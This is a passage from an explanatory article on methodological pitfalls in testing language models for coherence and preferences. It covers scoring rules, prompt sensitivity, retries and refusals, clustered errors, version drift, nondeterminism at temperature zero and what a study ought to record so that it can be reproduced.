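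The tolerance also affects how common incoherence appears to be. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.005 would cut the share of incoherent stock-days in Andrews and Sarkar's GPT-OSS-120B forecasts from 48 to 15 percent. They report the average profit, which doesn't require choosing a tolerance.

### Averaging before or after scoring

Under some scoring rules, averaging a model's probabilities before scoring can help the model but never hurt it. If several sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because the tester can combine the mixtures. Averaging can therefore turn a failure into a pass but never the reverse. Similarly, averaging forecasts before scoring can never raise the arbitrage profit.

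The majority rule gives no such guarantee, as an example from Wasson and colleagues shows:

| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | X, Y, Z |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | Y, Z, X |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Cycle |

Each set fits a ranking, but their average does not. A tester who averages first would report a cycle that appears in neither set.

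Averaging the two presentation orders can also reverse a result. Suppose a model picks whichever option comes first 95 percent of the time. If the tester always lists the options alphabetically, the model appears to rank A above B above C and passes even the 9-in-10 rule. If the tester averages both orders, every probability becomes 50 percent, so the model fails the 9-in-10 rule but passes the mixture rule. It shows no preference among the options in either case. Song and colleagues found that models passed the strict rules much more often before averaging, which suggests that position bias produced many of those passes.

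### Reading the answer from text or token probabilities

A tester can read next-token probabilities, as Wasson and colleagues did, instead of counting written replies. This removes the random variation between replies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example, with evenly spread question difficulty, in which this cuts the variance of a test's average score by two-thirds compared with grading one reply per question.

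Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute. If the model in the worked example answers with a single token, a temperature near zero raises each 60 percent preference to nearly 100 percent. Drawing one reply per pair would then produce a cycle almost every time, instead of 28 percent of the time. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

To use token probabilities, Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Claude, which does not provide them, and switch off reasoning in the other models. They also rescaled the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1. This made little difference because the two answers' combined probability already averaged at least 98 percent for every model. But if a model gave 3 percent to one answer, 2 percent to the other and the rest to the start of a refusal, rescaling would produce a 60 percent preference for the first answer.

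Free-text replies let a model reason before it chooses, but software then has to find the choice in the text. A program that takes the first capital A or B in a reply would record "A hard choice, but B" as A. Song and colleagues (2025) limited replies to one token because some base models wrote unusable text. That solves the problem of finding the choice, but it also prevents the model from reasoning first.

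### Whether prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Poor answer matching can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. It compared older scoring methods, which rely on the probabilities of the option labels or on fixed answer formats, with scoring by a language model that judged whether a reply meant the same as the correct answer.

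On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates when the researchers scored answers using label probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points with this method and 0.5 with the judge. Scoring with the judge also made the ranking of the four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

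Crude matching causes the problem, and a well-designed program can avoid it. On mathematics questions, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. Part of the improvement on multiple-choice questions may also come from a change in what the researchers measured, because the option label with the highest probability can differ from the answer a model writes.

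Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. This is convincing for average scores but less so for individual answers. When people marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, they gave all 12 replies to a question the same mark in 73 percent of cases overall, but in only 52 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For the remaining questions, at least one change in wording changed whether the model was right. A model's average score can stay stable despite such changes if the gains and losses cancel out.

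In a coherence test, one changed answer can make a whole group of answers fail. Thakur and colleagues used a language model to mark the replies, so crude matching can't explain the large wording effects they reported.

### Malformed replies, retries and refusals

Andrews and Sarkar accepted a reply only if it was in the requested format and gave a probability between 0 and 1. Otherwise they asked again. In the GPT-OSS-120B runs, 4,114 of 345,500 requests (1.2 percent) needed at least one retry. About half of the retries followed rate limits, which have nothing to do with the model's answer, so retrying is unlikely to have affected their results much.

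Retries distort a result when some answers fail more often than others. Suppose a model chooses A in 60 percent of its replies and B in 40 percent, but adds a long warning to half of its B replies, which breaks the required format. A tester who retries until the format is right will record A 75 percent of the time. The 7-in-10 rule would then count the model as preferring A, although it would count the original 60 percent as indifference. Reporting the number of retries for each question would help readers notice this.

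A model's score also depends on how refusals are counted. Cooper and colleagues report that GPT-4 refused to fully answer 18 percent of the items in ACCoRD, their consistency test for conceptual questions, and they mark its score as based on partial data. Suppose a model is consistent on 70 percent of the items it answers and refuses 18 percent of all items. Leaving out the refusals gives a score of 70 percent, counting them as failures gives 57 percent, and counting them as passes gives 75 percent. Leaving them out is fair only if the model would have been about as consistent on the refused items, which is doubtful if it mainly refuses contentious ones.

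When Claude Fable 5 refused a question, Cooper and colleagues used an answer from Claude Opus 5 instead. Fable 5's published score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index therefore reflects both models, and its 98 percent on decision theory questions may include answers from Opus 5. The combined score is useful to someone who would switch models after a refusal, but it doesn't show how well Fable 5 performs alone.

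Substituting one model's answer for another's is a particular problem in a consistency test because it can create false conflicts. Suppose Fable 5 gives "A and B" a probability of 30 percent but refuses to give one for A, so Opus 5 answers instead and gives A 25 percent. The two answers conflict, but each model could be coherent. In their announcement, Cooper and colleagues do not say how many substitutions there were or whether these replaced single answers or whole groups. Replacing whole groups would avoid such conflicts.

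### Answers that share an item

A large number of replies can make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a tester collects 60 replies for each of 100 separate triples and finds that the model picks the first-listed option half the time. If all 6,000 replies were independent, the standard error would be 0.65 percentage points. If the model always made the same choice within a triple, each set of 60 replies would count as only one observation, and the standard error would be 5 points.

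Real data usually fall between these extremes. Miller's clustered standard error deals with this by adding a term for scores in the same group:

SE<sub>clustered</sub>² = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ<sub>*c*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> (*s<sub>ic</sub>* − *s̄*)(*s<sub>jc</sub>* − *s̄*).

Here *n* is the number of scores, *s<sub>ic</sub>* is score *i* in group *c*, and *s̄* is the overall average. If scores in the same group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

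On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that correcting for clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered intervals from tables of evaluation results.

Andrews and Sarkar instead created 20,000 samples by drawing dates at random, with replacement, and calculated their confidence intervals from the spread of the samples' averages. They kept the two stocks sampled for each date together because events on one day can affect both.

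Preference tests are harder because triples can overlap. With 50 options there are 19,600 triples, and each option appears in 1,176 of them, so one option that the model judges erratically can cause many cycles. Treating each triple as a separate group would still make the result look too precise. Chawla and colleagues' simulations avoid this problem because the simulated triples overlap as the real ones do.

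### A study that audited its own ranking

In September 2026, Dipankar Sarkar (not the Sarkar who worked with Andrews) reported a check of his own evaluation in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*. He had ranked eight open models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions, when given the same prompt several times. The score measured repeatability rather than coherence, dividing the number of elements that two runs had in common by the number that appeared in either.

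Average scores ranged from 0.39 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.96 for MiniMax M2.1. To test how stable the ranking was, Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts and ranked the models again. GPT-OSS-120B stayed last in 99 percent of the samples, but the top two models each kept their places in only 68 percent, and the middle four in 27 to 48 percent. The top model's score was based on only three prompts.

Several undocumented choices also affected the results. Sarkar had measured some combinations of model and prompt more than once, in rounds with different time budgets. Models returned identical elements every time in 27.6 percent of the combinations when he gave priority to the rounds with larger budgets, and in 20.5 percent when he gave priority to the earliest rounds. This choice changed the scores of four of the eight models.

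Another result depended on the tolerance Sarkar used to decide how many runs were needed before the average number of extracted elements settled. The documentation gave the tolerance as 5 percent of the average, but the program used 0.05 of an element. The average settled before the last run in 80 of 98 cases with the documented tolerance and in 50 with the one in the program. In the remaining cases, the program still reported success at the last run, because it was then comparing the overall average with itself.

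An earlier version of the study also described DeepSeek and Zhipu models as inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew this claim after finding that his software treated any reply that took over 60 seconds as a connection failure. He could not confirm that this was the cause because the provider had since retired the models.

When Sarkar tried to query the eight ranked models again in August, about ten weeks after the original measurements, four were no longer available from the provider, so nobody can now repeat the study as designed through that service. The audit covers one small study of a specialised task, so it can't show how common such problems are. It was possible largely because Sarkar had saved 293 of the models' original outputs and could recalculate many of the results from them.

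## How model versions and run settings change the result

A model's plain name can point to different versions of the model at different times. OpenAI's model list, for example, has the plain name "gpt-4o" next to fixed versions, called snapshots, dated August and November 2024.

The same dated snapshot can give different answers depending on how the company running it sets it up. The company may start every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see. It also sets the default reasoning effort, the maximum length of a reply and the sampling settings, such as temperature. If anyone can download the model, many companies may host it, and some store its weights less precisely to save money.

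### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 got 97.6 percent of 500 primes right in March and 2.4 percent in June. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had made the model worse.

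In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023), Narayanan and Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime". They tested 500 non-prime numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite" (not prime). They argued that neither version could tell primes from composites, and that only the guess had changed.

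Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised their test to include 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a prime factor below 30, which make up about 95 percent of the composites in the range. The March version may have recognised even numbers and multiples of five without being able to factor 1,147, which is 31 × 37.

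A change in answer format explains another reported decline. The researchers asked for only code and submitted each reply to an online judge, which ran it. The share of GPT-4's replies that passed fell from 52 to 10 percent because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running. When everything but the code was removed, the share rose from 52 to 70 percent. The model had become better at programming, although its replies failed more often in software that ran them directly.

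The opinion survey is closest to a preference test. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of the 1,506 public poll questions in March and 22.1 percent in June. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them in both months, but 27 percent of its opinions changed. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8 percent of answers for March and 7.0 percent for June, so randomness explains little of the difference.

OpenAI had labelled these snapshots with different dates, so the experiment shows how much a named service can change between versions, but not that anyone secretly changed a fixed version.

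### Unannounced changes and substituted models

Later studies looked for changes within a single endpoint, an address at which one provider serves one model. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from call to call, so the researchers compared the averages of successive 24-call windows and flagged only differences far outside an endpoint's usual variation.

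Over more than four months in 2025, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a study that used ten endpoints for a month would have about an even chance of seeing at least one. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which made up most of the sample. The method cannot distinguish changes caused by a new model from those caused by new hardware or software. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

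Most endpoints do not return token probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, searched for prompts whose answer can begin with either of two words, even at temperature zero. A tiny change in the model can make it always begin with the same one. Eight of the 53 endpoints they monitored changed persistently within 23 days. In one case, Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The provider listed the switch in its public changelog, but a tester who missed the entry would have published results under the wrong model's name.

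Some changes affect only some requests or only one product. According to the same study, faults in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's replies for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times that year.

A change to the model or its settings partway through a consistency test can create false conflicts between answers. Replacing refusals with another model's answers can do the same. Testers can reduce the risk from mid-run changes by collecting related answers close together in time and by repeating a few fixed prompts at the start and end of the run.

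Differences between hosts can also affect a ranking. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) scored 18 models on how repetitive their writing was. They reached the best and worst models through resellers, and did not check whether those services differed from the developers' own in precision, default settings or system prompts. Part of each model's score may therefore come from its host.

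### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, a model always picks the likeliest next token, so identical prompts should produce identical replies. In practice they often don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to how busy the server is:

1. Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum affects the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because each 4 disappears in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.
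2. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on demand.
3. To keep the whole processor busy, the software splits up long sums differently for small and large batches. It may therefore add the numbers for the same request in a different order.
4. The scores of the possible next tokens shift slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, a different one can come out on top.
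5. The model continues from that token, and the rest of the reply can be different.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a server given exactly the same batch of requests returns the same output. Users can't control which other requests are in the batch, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. This variation is often attributed to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this plays no role in ordinary text generation.

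The open model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different replies when asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When researchers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten software increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

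LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version that slows inference by about 34 percent on average. It also works above temperature zero, where the tester gets the same sample each time by supplying a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. At release, it did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include many of the largest open models.

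Hardware and numerical precision also affect results. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed in batch size and in the type and number of processors. With the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or just under three problems. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. Models that reasoned at length were generally more sensitive, because a longer reply has more points where two possible next tokens are nearly tied and a small numerical difference can change which one is chosen.

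Near-ties are common in preference tests. If a model gives option A a probability of 50.1 percent and option B 49.9 percent, a small rounding difference can switch its answer at temperature zero from always A to always B. Yuan and colleagues recommend either running a test many times at a higher temperature and reporting the average with error bars, or using 32-bit numbers for a single run at temperature zero.

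Repeated runs also show how reliable a ranking is. Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)*, ran nine models three times each on 103 mapping tasks at temperature 1. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 61.7 percent (standard deviation 0.7 points) and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 57.9 percent (standard deviation 3.9 points), so a single run of each could have put DeepSeek ahead.

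### Settings that testers cannot choose

Several services no longer let users set the temperature. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any value but the default, according to LiteLLM, a tool for calling many providers' models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who tried to set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 got an error message that the model supports only 1. A tester can fix the random draws with a seed only if the provider accepts one.

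OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, ignores the temperature setting for Claude 5 Sonnet. A tester could therefore request a temperature of zero, get no error showing that the setting failed, and report a value that had no effect.

Reasoning is becoming harder to control. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Fable 5.1 sets when and how much it reasons, and returns an error if a user tries to switch reasoning off. Users of Claude Opus 5 can switch it off only when the effort level is "high" or below. According to OpenAI, users of GPT-6 Astra can change the effort level mid-conversation, so a single effort label may not describe a whole run.

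### Retired models and open weights

Providers eventually shut old models down. OpenAI has announced it will retire the November 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months after the snapshot's date. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, launched Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and promises to keep it for at least a year, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. A study can easily take that long from first experiment to publication.

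Once a model has been shut down, other researchers can rescore its saved replies but can't ask it anything new. If the original tester showed each pair of options in only one order, nobody can test the other order. Narayanan and Kapoor could test composite numbers because both GPT-4 snapshots were still running.

Anyone who keeps a copy of a model's open weights can run the same model years later. Open weights also help with forecasting tests, for which Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, recommend testing a model with fixed, published weights on texts that appeared after its release, because it cannot have seen them in training.

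A hosting company can change or replace the open model it serves, just as a developer can change or replace a closed model. Someone who downloads the weights still needs the original system prompt, software and numerical precision to reproduce a paper's answers, and enough hardware to run the model. Results from open models also may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

### Running both models on both prompts

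Researchers often improve their prompts between studies while developers release new models. Suppose a paper reports that preference cycles fell from 20 percent of triples with an old model and prompt to 6 percent with a new model and prompt, and credits the new model. To check this, a tester has to run both models on both prompts. These cycle rates are invented:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
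| Old model | 20% | 8% |
| New model | 18% | 6% |

Changing the model lowers the rate by 2 points with either prompt, while changing the prompt lowers it by 12 points with either model. The paper therefore attributed most of the improvement to the wrong cause.

The effects do not always add up so neatly. Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran both versions of GPT-3.5 on the prime-number task with and without an instruction to think step by step. The table gives the real accuracies:

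| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| June 2023 | 60.4% | 76.2% |

A paper that compared only the top-left and bottom-right results would report a gain of 25.7 points. The new version alone added 9.9 points and the instruction alone subtracted 0.9, so most of the gain appeared only when the two were combined. No single figure gives the model's share of the gain, so the paper should report all four results.

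The choice of prompts can favour one model. If researchers spent weeks adjusting a prompt to the old model, the new model may do badly with that prompt but well with a slightly different one, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about GPT-4. Researchers could detect this by also testing each model with a prompt adjusted to it, spending equal effort on each.

The same design works for other settings if both models accept them. If the new model allows only a temperature of 1, the tester should rerun the old model at 1 instead of using its published results at zero. The tester should also interleave requests to the two models, so that a fault or change during the test doesn't affect only one of them.

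### Whether newer models are more rational

Comparisons between older and newer models often change the reasoning setting too, because many newer models reason before answering by default, which many older ones did not do. Reasoning tends to raise compliance with the axioms, so a newer model may score higher even if the older one would have done as well with reasoning switched on.

To separate the effect of the model generation from the effect of reasoning, a tester would run both generations with and without reasoning. This is impossible with Fable 5.1 because its reasoning can't be switched off. The tester could instead run the models at several effort levels, but it is better to compare them by the number of reasoning tokens than by effort level, because "high" may mean different amounts of reasoning in different models.

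The evidence that reasoning affects coherence is clearer than the evidence that a model's age does, since the most coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's comparison was older than some of the others. One exception does not rule out a general trend, but it shows that a model's release date is not a reliable way to judge its coherence without testing.

Versions can also differ for reasons unrelated to reasoning effort. For example, further training on prisoner's dilemmas changed which decision theory Kimi K2.6 favoured. A claim about newer models should therefore rest on tests of several model families that use the same prompts and scoring rules. Otherwise, a change in one developer's training could look like a general improvement in rationality.

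### The minimum record

For SlopBench, Roongta and colleagues released their prompts, scoring code and all 19,928 replies, along with the route to each model. But their merged release does not record the time, temperature or seed of each run, so nobody can regenerate the replies exactly.

A study should publish at least the following:

- **Model:** the exact name requested, the name the service returned and the snapshot date. For downloaded weights, this means the revision, a checksum that identifies the file and the numerical precision.
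- **Route and dates:** the provider, any reseller, and the time of every request.
- **Prompts:** the full text of every message, including the system prompt, with a note if the service adds instructions of its own.
- **Reasoning and length:** the effort level, the token limit, the number of reasoning tokens used and the number of replies cut off.
- **Sampling:** the temperature, other sampling settings and seed, and whether the service accepted, rejected or ignored each one.
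- **Software and hardware:** the versions of the harness, task and dataset, and for a self-hosted model the inference software, processors and batch size.
- **Results:** the number of repeats, the spread between them, every raw reply, including refusals and failed calls, and the scoring code.

For a closed model, the raw replies are the most urgent item to save. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a missing setting or rewrite a lost scorer, but once the provider retires the model, they cannot collect its replies again.
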